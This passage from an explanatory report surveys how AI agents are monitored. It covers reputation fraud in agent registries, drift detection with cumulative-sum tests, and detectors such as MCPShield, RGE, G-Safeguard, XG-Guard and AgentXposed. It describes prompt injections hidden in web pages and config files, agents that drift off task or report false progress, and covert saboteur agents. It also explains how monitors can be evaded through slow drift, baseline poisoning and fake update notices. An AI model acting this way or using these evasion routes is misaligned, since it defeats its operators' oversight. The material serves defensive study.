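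An agent with a bad record can also gain by starting again under a new name. In the example, the sales agent's discounted score was 0.374 after ten bad dealings, and a new name would raise it to 0.5. Meunier and Major accept this weakness in Web Bot Auth. An operator can abandon one key address and set up another, and the scheme doesn't try to prevent this because it is meant to help honest operators who want sites to recognise their programs. A reputation system can discourage fresh starts by giving newcomers a score so low that no one gains from starting again. Honest newcomers then have to build up their scores through small orders, or put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat.

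False ratings can promote a friend or damage a rival. Even real customers may not rate honestly if they expect a rating in return. Yu and Singh (2002), in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite research on eBay which found that ratings were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated. This suggests that users returned favours and retaliated against criticism. A marketplace can reduce this pressure by hiding each rating until both parties have submitted theirs.

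Requiring proof of payment makes false ratings more expensive, though two colluding agents can pay each other and get most of the money back. Giving more weight to raters with a good record also helps, but an agent can provide honest service and still lie about its competitors. Using the median rating instead of the mean prevents a single extreme rating from changing the score much, but an attacker with enough fake identities can still outvote everyone else.

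### An open registry in practice

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company decides who may register or leave a rating. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. It has three registries, one for identities, one for ratings and one for independent checks of agents' work. The third was not yet running during the only study to cover several blockchains.

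For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, and found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings. They also downloaded the files these entries linked to and recorded fees and payments.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
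| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of leaving a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

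Most of the registrations were empty. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of the agents had no link to a description. The table's second row counts agents that declare a service, so the share that would have answered a request could be even lower.

Xiong and colleagues tested the ratings against four conditions and found that they met none. The conditions were that ratings measure the same thing on the same scale, that a few hostile ratings can't shift the score arbitrarily, that each rating reflects a real interaction, and that manipulation costs more than it can earn. Reviewers used scales of 0–5 and 0–100 under the same label, and some entered revenue in dollars where others entered a quality score. The registry's summary function takes a plain average of these mixed values. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that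 average to zero.

Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this trick, but the typical agent would still need only one extra perfect rating to reach an average of 90. On Base that rating would cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent in the payment data had received 70 cents. An attacker's profit would be large in percentage terms but tiny in cash, so we can't tell from these records how the registry would perform if large sums depended on it.

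The figures for coordinated reviewers are less certain. Xiong and colleagues traced which account first funded each reviewer's account, and flagged reviewers who shared a funder. A shared funder doesn't prove fraud, because a platform that sets up accounts for its customers could leave the same trail. However, the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent customers. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether anyone lost money as a result.

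The ERC-8004 specification warns about fake reviewers and, instead of recommending an average of every rating, requires anyone who requests a summary to name the reviewers to include. This would work for a retailer that already knows a few honest coffee buyers, but not for one that came to the registry because it knew nobody. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry tie each rating to a payment or a completed task, use a median or another robust average, and limit the influence of reviewers funded by the same source, but they haven't tested such a registry.

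An ERC-8004 identity is also a token that its owner can sell, and the ratings stay attached to the token. A fraudster could therefore buy the sales agent's record of 200 good dealings instead of earning one. The blockchain records every transfer, so a careful customer could disregard dealings from before the agent was sold, but hijacking an agent or changing its model doesn't create a transfer record.

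## How can a monitor tell a real change from ordinary variation?

A reputation score changes only after someone records the outcome of an exchange. A monitor can react sooner by comparing an agent's current behaviour with a baseline. But behaviour varies even when nothing is wrong, so the monitor needs an estimate of normal variation before it can treat a departure from the baseline as a real change.

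### What to compare the agent with

The obvious baseline is the agent's own past. The retailer has months of quotes between £38 and £42, so £46 stands out even if nobody at the firm knows what coffee should cost. The baseline also covers habits nobody would think to write down, such as the hour when the sales agent usually replies. But it can't reveal an overcharge present from the first day, and it doesn't exist for a new supplier. It also can't distinguish a price rise caused by a poor harvest from one caused by a hijacking.

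Comparing an agent with its peers, other agents in the same role, helps a monitor account for shared causes such as the harvest. If four other suppliers' agents also went from about £40 to about £45 that week, the retailer has an innocent explanation for most of the rise. If they are still quoting £40, the retailer should look harder at this supplier. The peers have to be comparable, though, since a supplier that gives 60 days' credit may have good reason to charge more. The comparison can also miss an abnormal change if all the peers change together. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a peer comparison in its defence against malicious tool servers. Users share evidence about servers, and the defence treats a server as more suspicious if it departs from that evidence. The paper's results don't separate the effect of this sharing from that of the other checks.

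A written specification, such as a contract or a list of permitted actions, works from the first day, and an attacker can't shift it by changing the agent's behaviour gradually. However, it covers only what its author thought of. The £46 quote is within the £50 limit, so that rule doesn't reveal a problem, but the request for advance payment conflicts with the retailer's instruction to pay on delivery. Rules about single actions also do little to define how often those actions should happen. For example, a rule that allows questions about an invoice may not separate one question, which may be acceptable, from ten in a week, which are not.

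### Why identical runs differ

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks among the likely ones at random. Operators can set it to take the most probable word every time, but small rounding differences in the arithmetic can still change the choice when two words are nearly tied. An agent's later steps build on its earlier choices, so an agent that happens to look up a customer's history before the price list may offer a different discount.

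A single run before and after an update can't show that the update changed anything, because repeated runs of the same system can differ substantially. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this happens even under settings that users expect to be deterministic, and that averages over a whole test can hide instability on individual tasks. It also cites a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than the differences between repeated runs of the same system.

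Monitors built on language models also vary from run to run. Zhou and colleagues checked the same harmless servers five times with the monitor MCPShield, running on the model Qwen3-235B. It wrongly flagged between 18 and 35 per cent of them, depending on the run, even though they had set the monitor's model to its most repeatable setting.

A baseline becomes more precise with more observations. Suppose the retailer counts the sales agent's out-of-role requests, meaning requests for things it doesn't need to sell coffee, such as the retailer's approval limit. If the agent makes one such request in 50 actions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate is 0.05 to 11 per cent. With 20 in 1,000 actions, the interval narrows to 1.2 to 3.1 per cent.

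These ranges assume that each action is independent. But one odd step often leads to another, so 1,000 actions from ten long conversations contain less information than 1,000 from separate conversations. The supplier can account for this by running the same order through its agent, say, 30 times and recording the spread. The retailer can't restart the supplier's agent, so it has to build its baseline from past dealings.

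### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose the retailer has established that 2 per cent of the sales agent's actions are normally out-of-role requests, and it wants to know if this rises to 10 per cent. One more request proves little, since the agent makes one in every 50 actions anyway. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for checking factory output, adds up the evidence from successive actions. The total S starts at zero, and after each action the monitor calculates:

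S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio)

The log-likelihood ratio measures how much better an action fits changed behaviour than normal behaviour. An out-of-role request has a probability of 0.10 after the change and 0.02 before it. The natural logarithm of 0.10 ÷ 0.02 is 1.61, so each request adds 1.61 to the total. An ordinary action has a probability of 0.90 after the change and 0.98 before it. The logarithm of 0.90 ÷ 0.98 is −0.085, so each ordinary action subtracts 0.085. The "max" keeps the total from falling below zero. Without it, a year of good behaviour would push the total so low that a hijacking could go unnoticed for months.

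The monitor raises an alarm when S goes above a threshold, h. One request takes S from 0 to 1.61, and 19 ordinary actions bring it back to 0. With h = 7, five requests within 17 actions would set off the alarm, as would six within 37.

At the normal rate, the total falls by 0.051 per action on average, so it stays near zero. At the new rate, it rises by 0.084 per action (0.10 × 1.61 − 0.90 × 0.085). Dividing 7 by 0.084 gives an average delay of roughly 83 actions. If the sales agent takes 20 actions a day, the retailer would wait about four days and receive about eight out-of-role requests in that time.

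False alarms come at least eʰ actions apart on average, which is about 1,100 actions for h = 7. This is because the total starts afresh each time it returns to zero. While behaviour is normal, each fresh start has at most a 1 in eʰ chance of reaching h before the total returns to zero, and each attempt takes at least one action.

| Threshold h | Average delay after the change | Average gap between false alarms, at least |
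|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 actions | 20 actions |
| 5 | 59 actions | 150 actions |
| 7 | 83 actions | 1,100 actions |
| 9 | 107 actions | 8,100 actions |

Raising h by 1 adds about 12 actions to the detection delay but multiplies the guaranteed gap between false alarms by 2.7. The longer delay is therefore worth accepting unless the agent can do serious damage in a dozen actions. The actual gap can also be much longer than the guaranteed one. For these rates, the average gap at h = 7 is over 20,000 actions.

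That figure again assumes that actions are independent. Richard and colleagues warn that correlated errors can make a measurement look more certain than it is. In this case, a harmless conversation that produces five odd requests in a row would set off the alarm. The retailer also has to guess what the new rate will be. If the rate rises only to 5 per cent, the test in the example takes more than 400 actions on average to raise an alarm, because the effects of the odd requests and the ordinary actions almost cancel out. An attacker who kept the rate at 4 per cent would usually go undetected for much longer. The retailer could tune the test to a rate of 5 per cent instead, but it would then take longer to detect a rise to 10 per cent.

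### Learning from past runs

Someone must choose what the cumulative-sum test counts. TraceAegis, by Liu and colleagues, instead learns the usual pattern of an agent's tool calls from past normal runs. It has to allow for harmless differences in the order of these calls, since their clinic agent, for example, may look up orthopaedics before or after psychiatry.

TraceAegis sorts the tools into levels and puts tools that appear in either order on the same level. It then cuts each run into short units, so a referral to two departments becomes two units, one for each department. A language model combines similar units into rules, such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics". The structural check looks for unfamiliar units in a new run, and the semantic check uses a language model to compare the run with the rules.

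When Liu and colleagues removed the levels, F1 in the clinic test fell from 0.95 to 0.50 with one language model and from 0.97 to 0.76 with another. They attribute the drop to rules that mixed several departments together.

The other test of TraceAegis used a purchasing agent at a car manufacturer that works out which division should handle a request, checks the size of the budget and submits the order. TraceAegis caught all 150 runs with an unfamiliar sequence of calls, with each of five language models. It caught fewer of the runs that followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as an order for an audit service that went to the equipment division. It caught between 64 and 130 of these 150 runs, depending on the model. GPT-OSS-120B caught 130 as part of TraceAegis but only 13 on its own.

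The purchasing F1 of 0.96 given earlier comes from the study's introduction, which appears to swap the two tests. The best scores in the detailed results are 0.94 for purchasing and 0.97 for the clinic. The reported accuracy is consistent with a test of 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. If so, the best purchasing version wrongly flagged about 18 normal runs, or 6 per cent. At that rate, a supplier whose agent handled 100 normal orders a day would have about six false alarms to check each day.

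In a technology company's security exercise, Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent that looks for flaws in software. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies in the sequence of steps. In one attack, an instruction hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the code.

MCPShield protects agents that use other people's tool servers from attacks including the "rug pull", in which a server behaves well until agents trust it and then changes. It treats the first five calls as the baseline. After every three further calls, a language model compares the server's recent behaviour with the baseline and rates the drift from 1 to 5. The default threshold for rejecting the server is 4. The model is instructed to reserve high scores for behaviour that contradicts the tool's description or has risky side effects, so a server that only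 adds a tool should pass.

Zhou and colleagues tested 16 rug pulls, all of which succeeded against undefended agents. The full MCPShield system stopped 79 to 98 per cent of them on average, depending on the language model. Earlier checks, which send the server mock requests and watch what it does during a call, stopped most of these attacks. The comparison over time caught 14 to 88 per cent of the attacks those checks missed. These last percentages are very rough because each is based on about two to six attacks per run.

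Zhou and colleagues' claim that MCPShield avoids false positives is fair for some models but not for all. On average, the whole system wrongly rejected 2 per cent of harmless servers with GPT-4o-mini and 29 per cent with Qwen3-235B.

Five calls are also too few to show how often something rare happens. If 2 per cent of calls are odd, a five-call baseline has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. If the rate then rises to 10 per cent, there is still a 73 per cent chance that the next three calls will all look normal. Windows this short are suited to detecting blatant changes, such as a weather tool that starts asking for passwords.

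### Checking the instructions before the agent acts

Some changes are visible before they affect what an agent does. Many agents rely on skill files, text documents with instructions for particular jobs, and a person or the agent itself may edit them. Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, score each edit by whether it makes the agent more likely to seek sensitive data. The scoring works like this:

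1. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning, converts the old and new versions of the file into lists of 4,096 numbers. The software scales each list to a length of 1.
2. The software subtracts the old list from the new one and scales the difference to a length of 1. This gives d, the direction in which the meaning has moved.
3. The software calculates score = w · d + b. The list of weights w and the constant b come from edits that people have already labelled, and "·" means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results.

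A positive score means the edit made the file more data-seeking. Leshin and colleagues took 63 public skill files and created altered versions, which gave 68 pairs. They scored each pair with weights learned from the other 67. The score had the right sign for 62 pairs, or 91.2 per cent, and the six mistakes all had scores near zero. The rank correlation between the scores and the labels was 0.82, where 1 would mean that both ranked the edits identically.

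Simple word-matching rules got 63.2 per cent right, while the language model GPT-5.4 got all 68 right. Leshin and colleagues would still use their own method for frequent checks because it is fast and always gives the same score for the same edit. They suggest using a language model when a serious decision depends on the result.

The test doesn't measure how many false alarms the method would produce, because every edit in it clearly increased or decreased data-seeking, whereas most real edits do neither. Step 2 may increase false alarms, since it gives a corrected spelling mistake the same length as a new page of instructions. When Leshin and colleagues ran the system on their own engineering assistant, the highest-scoring edit had added instructions for logging in to remote machines and setting up new ones. That edit deserves a second look, but it is also an ordinary one for an engineering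 assistant.

The method could work between two firms. The supplier would run the first two steps itself and send only the differences to a trusted third party, which would calculate the scores and pass them to the retailer, so the retailer would never see the files. This assumes the supplier cooperates, because a dishonest one could submit fake files. The method would also miss a hijacking that left the files unchanged, such as one caused by an instruction in an email.

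### When no single step looks wrong

An agent can also stray from its task in small steps that each look reasonable. A sales agent preparing a quote might check the customer's past orders, then its payment history, then its contracts with other suppliers. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether monitors can detect this gradual change.

One study used 216 traces of agents working on computer administration tasks. In half of them, the agent drifted into an attack using only ordinary tools. The study first scored every step with nine measures, each calculated by three language models. The best combination had an AUROC of 0.73, and a measure of how complex each command looked was close to chance. Rating each whole trace for departures from the agent's role, goal and evidence gave an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.99. The comparison overstates the advantage of rating whole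 traces, because the first test counted every step in a drifting trace as abnormal, including the steps before the drift began.

Their monitor, RGE (for role, goal and evidence), uses a language model to describe each step in relation to the task. Fixed formulas then turn the description into a deviation score, u, and add it to a running total:

s(t) = 0.85 × s(t−1) + u(t)

The monitor raises an alarm if the running total, s, goes above 0.65, though a few other rules can also trigger one. This total shrinks by 15 per cent at every step, whereas the cumulative-sum test subtracts a fixed amount for each ordinary action. In one trace, an agent had finished turning a computer's volume up to maximum but carried on with plausible checks. Its next three steps had deviations of 0.47, 0.38 and 0.54. None of these would have set off the alarm alone, but the total rose from 0.47 to 0.78 and then 1.20,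 which triggered the alarm at the second step. In a similar trace about company accounts, the total peaked at 0.64 and the monitor did not detect the agent.

A monitor that uses this shrinking total can also miss very slow drift. If every step deviates by the same amount, the total levels off at that amount divided by 0.15. If an agent stays below 0.0975 per step, its total never reaches 0.65.

For the main test, He and colleagues used 248 traces of desktop tasks, questions about company accounts and searches of patient records. The agent behaved normally in 80 traces and drifted in 81. In the other 87, it appeared to make progress but left gaps, relied on weak evidence or continued after the work was done. They ran RGE and four earlier monitors, one of them in two versions, on the same traces. The table gives averages over the three kinds of task and three language models.

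| Monitor | What it judges | F1 on drift | F1 on false progress | Normal traces left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Each action against fixed rules | 0.00 | 0.00 | 99.1% |
| R-Judge | Current step | 0.29 | 0.01 | 99.1% |
| R-Judge | Last three steps | 0.32 | 0.00 | 99.6% |
| AgentAuditor | Complete trace | 0.30 | 0.01 | 99.6% |
| MAS-Shield | Each step, with rules made for the task | 0.66 | 0.68 | 3.4% |
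| RGE | Trace so far, against the task | 0.86 | 0.34 | 99.1% |

Seeing more of the trace barely helped. AgentAuditor read the complete record and did no better than R-Judge, which read three steps. Both check for unsafe behaviour in general, and an agent that reads one contract too many may not look unsafe unless the monitor compares its actions with the task. MAS-Shield flagged almost every normal trace, so its scores are less impressive than they look, since a monitor that flagged everything would score about 0.67 on drift.

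The earlier monitors were at a disadvantage because they were built for other purposes and ran with their default settings. AgentSpec had only three rules, which covered deleting files, sending data out and opening system files, and a real operator would write more. The examples of drift that He and colleagues designed were also based on the three categories that RGE measures. The results are good evidence that monitors built for safety violations miss this kind of drift, but weaker evidence that RGE would do as well on drift that somebody else designed.

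False progress was much harder to detect. With GPT-4o as its language model, RGE caught 30 of 31 cases in desktop tasks, but only one of 26 in company accounts and one of 30 in patient records. On a desktop, the monitor can see when a task is finished, for example because the volume is already at maximum. Reading accounts leaves no such sign, and an extra check looks the same whether the agent is drifting or being careful.

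The traces averaged only eight steps, so this is drift within a single task. RGE also restarts with each new task, so it would not add up gradual price increases over months of separate orders that each matched their own instructions.

### Should the baseline keep learning?

Suppose the sales agent raises its price by 20p a week from £40, and the retailer's monitor sounds an alarm when a quote is more than £2 above the average of the previous four weeks. Each new quote is only 50p above that average, so the alarm never sounds, even when the price reaches £46 after 30 weeks. If the monitor had compared each quote with the original £40, the alarm would have sounded in week 11, at £42.20.

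The cumulative-sum test has the same weakness if the monitor keeps updating its estimate of the normal rate. Suppose each new action makes up 1 per cent of the estimate, and the rate of out-of-role requests rises from 2 to 10 per cent. After 83 actions at the higher rate, the estimated normal rate has climbed to about 6.5 per cent. Another out-of-role request then adds only 0.43 to the total instead of 1.61, and the alarm may never come. In TraceAegis, a mistake of this kind lasts until somebody rebuilds the baseline. New runs can add relationships between tools but can't remove old ones, so if a hijacked run gets into the learning data, its sequence of calls remains acceptable.

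A fixed baseline, by contrast, can go out of date. If the market price of coffee rises to £45 and stays there, a baseline of £40 produces a false alarm every morning, and people soon ignore the alarms. Agents can also change without a software update because they remember earlier work. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical military system that passes both its observations and its own inferences from one watch to the next. Its behaviour may change while its software stays the same, so nothing prompts anyone to retest it. Freezing its memory would keep the old test results valid but remove the ability that made the system useful.

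The retailer could keep a moving baseline to detect sudden jumps and a fixed one to show how much the price has changed overall. It could also add new quotes to the moving baseline only after the coffee has arrived and someone has compared the price with the market. The baseline would then adapt more slowly, but it would be harder for an attacker to make the monitor treat bad behaviour as normal.

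When the supplier replaces the model behind its agent, the retailer has to collect a new baseline, and its monitor will be less reliable until it has enough data. An attacker could exploit this by announcing a fake update, possibly through a hijacked sales agent, so the retailer should confirm the update with a person at the supplier before discarding the old baseline.

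## Can the messages between agents show which one has changed?

When several agents discuss the same task, a monitor can compare their messages with each other instead of with each agent's past messages. It can then judge an agent it has never seen before.

### From a conversation to a graph

A multi-agent system can be represented as a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) connected by links (edges). Each agent is a node, and an edge runs from one agent to another if the first sends messages to the second. The monitor passes each agent's messages through an embedding model, like the one Leshin and colleagues used on skill files, and attaches the resulting list of numbers to the agent's node. Messages with similar meanings get similar lists.

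Suppose the retailer lets four of its own agents decide whether to accept the £46 quote and the request for advance payment. The purchasing, stock and finance agents recommend paying on delivery. The fourth, a research agent that looks up suppliers, argues for paying at once because a web page it read contained a hidden instruction. Each agent reads what the other three write. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two, which are enough to show the arithmetic.

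A graph neural network is a program that updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, with weights that it learned in training. One round could work like this:

1. For each agent, the network averages the numbers of the agents it reads. The research agent's neighbours have (8, 2), (9, 1) and (7, 3), which average (8, 2).
2. The network combines this average with the agent's own numbers. Suppose it has learned to subtract half the average. The research agent's (2, 8) then becomes (−2, 7).
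3. The monitor compares the new lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. An agent's anomaly score is minus its average similarity to all the agents, including itself:

score(i) = −(1/N) × Σ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

N is the number of agents, zᵢ is agent i's new list, and the sum runs over every agent j. A higher score (closer to zero in this example) means the agent is more unusual.

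| Agent | Own numbers | Neighbours' average | After the round | Score without the round | Score after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | (8, 2) | (6, 4) | (5, 0) | −0.86 | −0.67 |
| Stock | (9, 1) | (5.7, 4.3) | (6.2, −1.2) | −0.82 | −0.60 |
| Finance | (7, 3) | (6.3, 3.7) | (3.8, 1.2) | −0.89 | −0.71 |
| Research | (2, 8) | (8, 2) | (−2, 7) | −0.61 | −0.07 |

The research agent already had the highest score, but the round widened its lead over the next agent from 0.22 to 0.53. If the network's weights had added the neighbours' average instead of subtracting half of it, the four agents' scores would have become almost identical and the lead would have shrunk to 0.03.

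### Learning from labelled attacks

In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a graph neural network on conversations in which they knew which agents were attackers. All the conversations came from teams running on the language model GPT-4o-mini. G-Safeguard attaches numbers to the edges as well as the nodes, so it accounts for what each agent sent to each of the others. Its last step turns each node's numbers into a probability that the agent is an attacker, instead of using the similarity score in the example.

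The tests covered three kinds of attack. In prompt injection, some agents answering common-sense, exam or school maths questions had instructions to persuade the others of a wrong answer or to reject the others' answers. In the tool attack, an agent picked up a malicious instruction from a tool's output and passed it on. In the memory attack, an agent received false information and argued from it. The agents communicated in a chain, a tree, a star (with one agent at the centre) or a random pattern.

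Wang and colleagues measured the share of agents that gave a wrong or malicious response. On common-sense questions with GPT-4o-mini, the share started at 29 per cent. After three rounds of discussion, it was 45 to 54 per cent without a defence, depending on the pattern, and 27.5 to 32 per cent with G-Safeguard. G-Safeguard therefore prevented most of the spread but didn't correct the initial mistakes. The effects were largest in teams running on DeepSeek-V3, where the share in a random pattern reached 76 per cent without G-Safeguard and 32 per cent with it.

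After training on teams of eight agents, G-Safeguard also reduced the share of bad responses in a team of 65, from 51 to 12 per cent. But it increased the share for Claude 3.5 Haiku under tool attacks in all four patterns. The range was 17 to 26 per cent without G-Safeguard and 24 to 29 per cent with it.

When G-Safeguard flags an agent, it removes the agent's outgoing edges. The flagged agent can still read the discussion, but the other agents don't receive its messages in later rounds. This happens only after the first round, so an agent that acts on the first message it reads gets no protection.

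### Learning without attacks

An operator rarely has a collection of labelled attacks, and the next attack may not resemble them. BlindGuard, by Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, learns from normal conversations only. It creates its own abnormal examples by picking some agents at random and disturbing their numbers:

disturbed x = x + 0.8 × ‖x‖ × random direction

‖x‖ means the length of the list x, so each disturbance is 80 per cent as large as the original. BlindGuard then combines the agent's own numbers with the average of its neighbours and the average of the whole team. During training, it learns to give normal agents similar results and disturbed agents different ones. In use, it scores agents with the formula in the example above.

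Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on the memory attack. Its AUROC was 0.60 to 0.64, compared with about 0.95 when it had trained on the kind of attack it was tested on. BlindGuard scored 0.73 to 0.79 on the memory attack. The test covered only one pair of attacks and one set of questions, but it shows how much G-Safeguard depends on having trained on similar attacks.

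BlindGuard also ran quickly, adding about two seconds to three rounds of discussion, which took 0.53 minutes without it and 0.56 minutes with it. Miao and colleagues say it cuts a flagged agent's links in both directions, but their formula removes only the outgoing ones.

### Reading single words

Both detectors compress a whole reply into one list of numbers, which can hide a short malicious phrase in an otherwise ordinary message. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced XG-Guard, which also turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into its own list of numbers. XG-Guard averages the agents' numbers to get the theme of the discussion, once for whole replies and once for tokens. An agent whose numbers are far from the theme gets a high score.

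Like BlindGuard, XG-Guard trains on normal conversations. It learns to match each agent with the theme of its own conversation and not with the theme of another, picked at random. It combines the two scores like this, after putting them on the same scale:

final score = reply score + covariance × token score

The covariance is positive if the two scores tend to rise and fall together across agents, and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions. A few strange words can pull the token theme towards the attackers, which makes the honest agents look unusual. The covariance then becomes negative and reverses the token scores. When Pan and colleagues replaced this formula with a simple average, AUROC on tool attacks fell from about 0.99 to 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

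The token scores also show an operator which words led to an alarm. In one example, XG-Guard highlighted a phrase about finding someone's personal details. It sometimes highlights punctuation too, so its explanations are not fully reliable.

Pan and colleagues ran all three detectors on the same tests, with GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the four communication patterns.

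| Attack | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common-sense questions | 0.98–1.00 | 0.75–0.84 | 0.87–0.91 |
| Prompt injection, exam questions | 0.98–1.00 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Prompt injection, school maths | 0.98–0.99 | 0.56–0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Tool attack | 0.98–1.00 | 0.80–0.94 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG data | 0.98–1.00 | 0.76–0.87 | 0.99–1.00 |
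| Memory attack, common-sense questions | 0.95–0.96 | 0.71–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 |

XG-Guard performs nearly as well as G-Safeguard without using any labelled attacks. Pan and colleagues claim that its AUROC is above 0.90 in every setting, but two of their results are 0.87 and 0.898. They also chose different training settings for different tests, and an operator preparing for an unknown attack wouldn't know which to use.

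Better detection did not always reduce the damage. On common-sense questions, with agents linked in a random pattern, XG-Guard had an AUROC of 0.91 and BlindGuard had 0.75, but 25 per cent of responses were bad with either defence, compared with 38 per cent with none. XG-Guard cuts a flagged agent's incoming and outgoing links.

### The monitor knew how many attackers there were

In the main tests of BlindGuard and XG-Guard, exactly three agents were attackers, and the monitor flagged the three agents with the highest scores. This makes the task much easier than it would be in practice. A monitor that always flags three agents would flag three honest ones if there were no attackers.

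The published figures let us estimate how often honest agents were flagged even with this help. They are consistent with teams of eight and an AUROC calculated from the three flags instead of the underlying scores. If that is right, the monitor flagged one honest agent for each attacker it missed, and an AUROC of 0.80 means it caught 75 per cent of the attackers and flagged 15 per cent of the honest agents. XG-Guard's lowest result, 0.87, would mean it caught 84 per cent of attackers and flagged about 10 per cent of honest agents.

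Miao and colleagues also tried a version of BlindGuard that flags any agent above a fixed score. It did about as well as the original in a chain or tree but worse in some other patterns. In a star, for instance, 16 per cent of responses under the memory attack were bad with the fixed score, compared with 9 per cent with the original's three flags. These figures measure the damage that got through, so an operator can't use them to estimate how many false alarms to expect from a healthy team.

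### Agents that hide their intention

Many of the attackers in these tests argue openly for a wrong answer or pass on a malicious instruction. A cleverer attacker would try to blend in. Miao and colleagues tested one that imitated the reasoning behind the correct answer while defending a wrong one, and BlindGuard still detected it with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.84. They also had one attacker behave strangely to draw attention away from the others. When the agents were connected in a star pattern, 36 per cent of responses were bad with no defence, compared with 20 per cent with G-Safeguard and 17 per cent with BlindGuard.

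Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, studied agents that seem cooperative throughout. One kind steers the team towards a defensible but worse answer, and another gradually changes the question. A third presents false information as common knowledge, and a fourth wastes time on needless detail. The researchers put one such agent into teams running on GPT-4o-mini and gave them 100 questions from each of six tests. The teams had a coordinator, discussed the question as equals, or worked in layers, with agents at the top directing those below.

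In teams of equals, accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent on programming tasks when the hidden agent changed the question, and from 70 to 45 per cent on biographies when it presented false information. In teams with a coordinator, the largest fall on programming was from 72 to 56 per cent. In Xie and colleagues' table, the accuracy of layered teams on school maths fell from 94 to 69 per cent when the agent changed the question, although the researchers say it stayed high and describe these teams as fairly robust. Smaller differences could be chance, since the margins of error are often 4 or 5 points.

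The agent that wasted time hardly affected accuracy, but it increased the tokens a team of equals used on exam questions by 68 per cent, and operators usually pay by the token. A monitor that only checked answers would miss the increase.

To find these agents, Xie and colleagues built AgentXposed, which uses a language model rather than a graph neural network. The model rates each agent from 1 to 10 on six traits from HEXACO, a model of human personality that includes honesty and humility. The first ratings come from the agent's role and early messages. If later ratings differ from these by more than one point on average, AgentXposed asks the agent follow-up questions, based on a technique for interrogating criminal suspects, and rates the answers. The ratings can be useful whether or not the agent has anything like a personality, because they only have to change when its behaviour does.

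Among the less obvious attacks, AgentXposed was best at detecting agents that promoted a worse answer in layered teams, with an F1 of 0.81. The percentages are consistent with it catching 62 of 80 hidden agents and raising 12 false alarms. It was worst at detecting agents that wasted time in teams of equals, with an F1 of 0.65, consistent with 45 of 80 caught and 14 false alarms. For more obvious attacks in teams with a coordinator, F1 was above 0.89. The detection tests used only exam questions. Xie and colleagues compared HEXACO with other personality models but not with a graph detector, so we don't know whether one such as XG-Guard would have found more of these agents.

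In tests with the agent that promoted a worse answer, removing the flagged agent raised accuracy by about 10 points in several settings but lowered it on programming tasks in all three kinds of team. Xie and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the team was smaller. Reminding the agent of its proper role instead raised accuracy on those tasks by 2 to 4 points.

### When the odd one out is right

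Suppose that instead of reading a hidden instruction, the retailer's research agent had found a reliable report that the coffee harvest had failed, and it argued for paying in advance because this supplier would soon sell out. If it wrote much the same message, its numbers would be the same as in the example. The monitor would cut it off, and the other three agents would lose the one piece of information they needed.

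The tests don't show how often this would happen, because none of the three detectors was tested on a separate group of honest dissenters. The attackers in the memory attack come close to being one. They were told to answer from the documents they received and convince the others, but the documents were false. An honest agent with true documents that nobody else had seen would probably write in a similar way, yet G-Safeguard's training data labels this behaviour as an attack.

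However, G-Safeguard doesn't treat every mistake as an attack. Honest agents often gave wrong answers in these tests, and the detector still separated them from the attackers almost perfectly. It may have learned to recognise insistence instead, in which case it could wrongly flag an honest agent that argues hard for an unpopular view. Researchers could check this by giving one agent a true fact that the others lack and counting how often the detector cuts that agent off.

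BlindGuard and XG-Guard also need most of the team to be sound, an assumption that Pan and colleagues state. If the purchasing, stock and finance agents were all hijacked, the research agent would still get the highest score, even though it was the only sound one. A faulty update to a model that all four agents share could cause a similar problem without an attacker, because none of them would stand out. Pan and colleagues warn that unannounced updates of this kind could also make the detector unstable.

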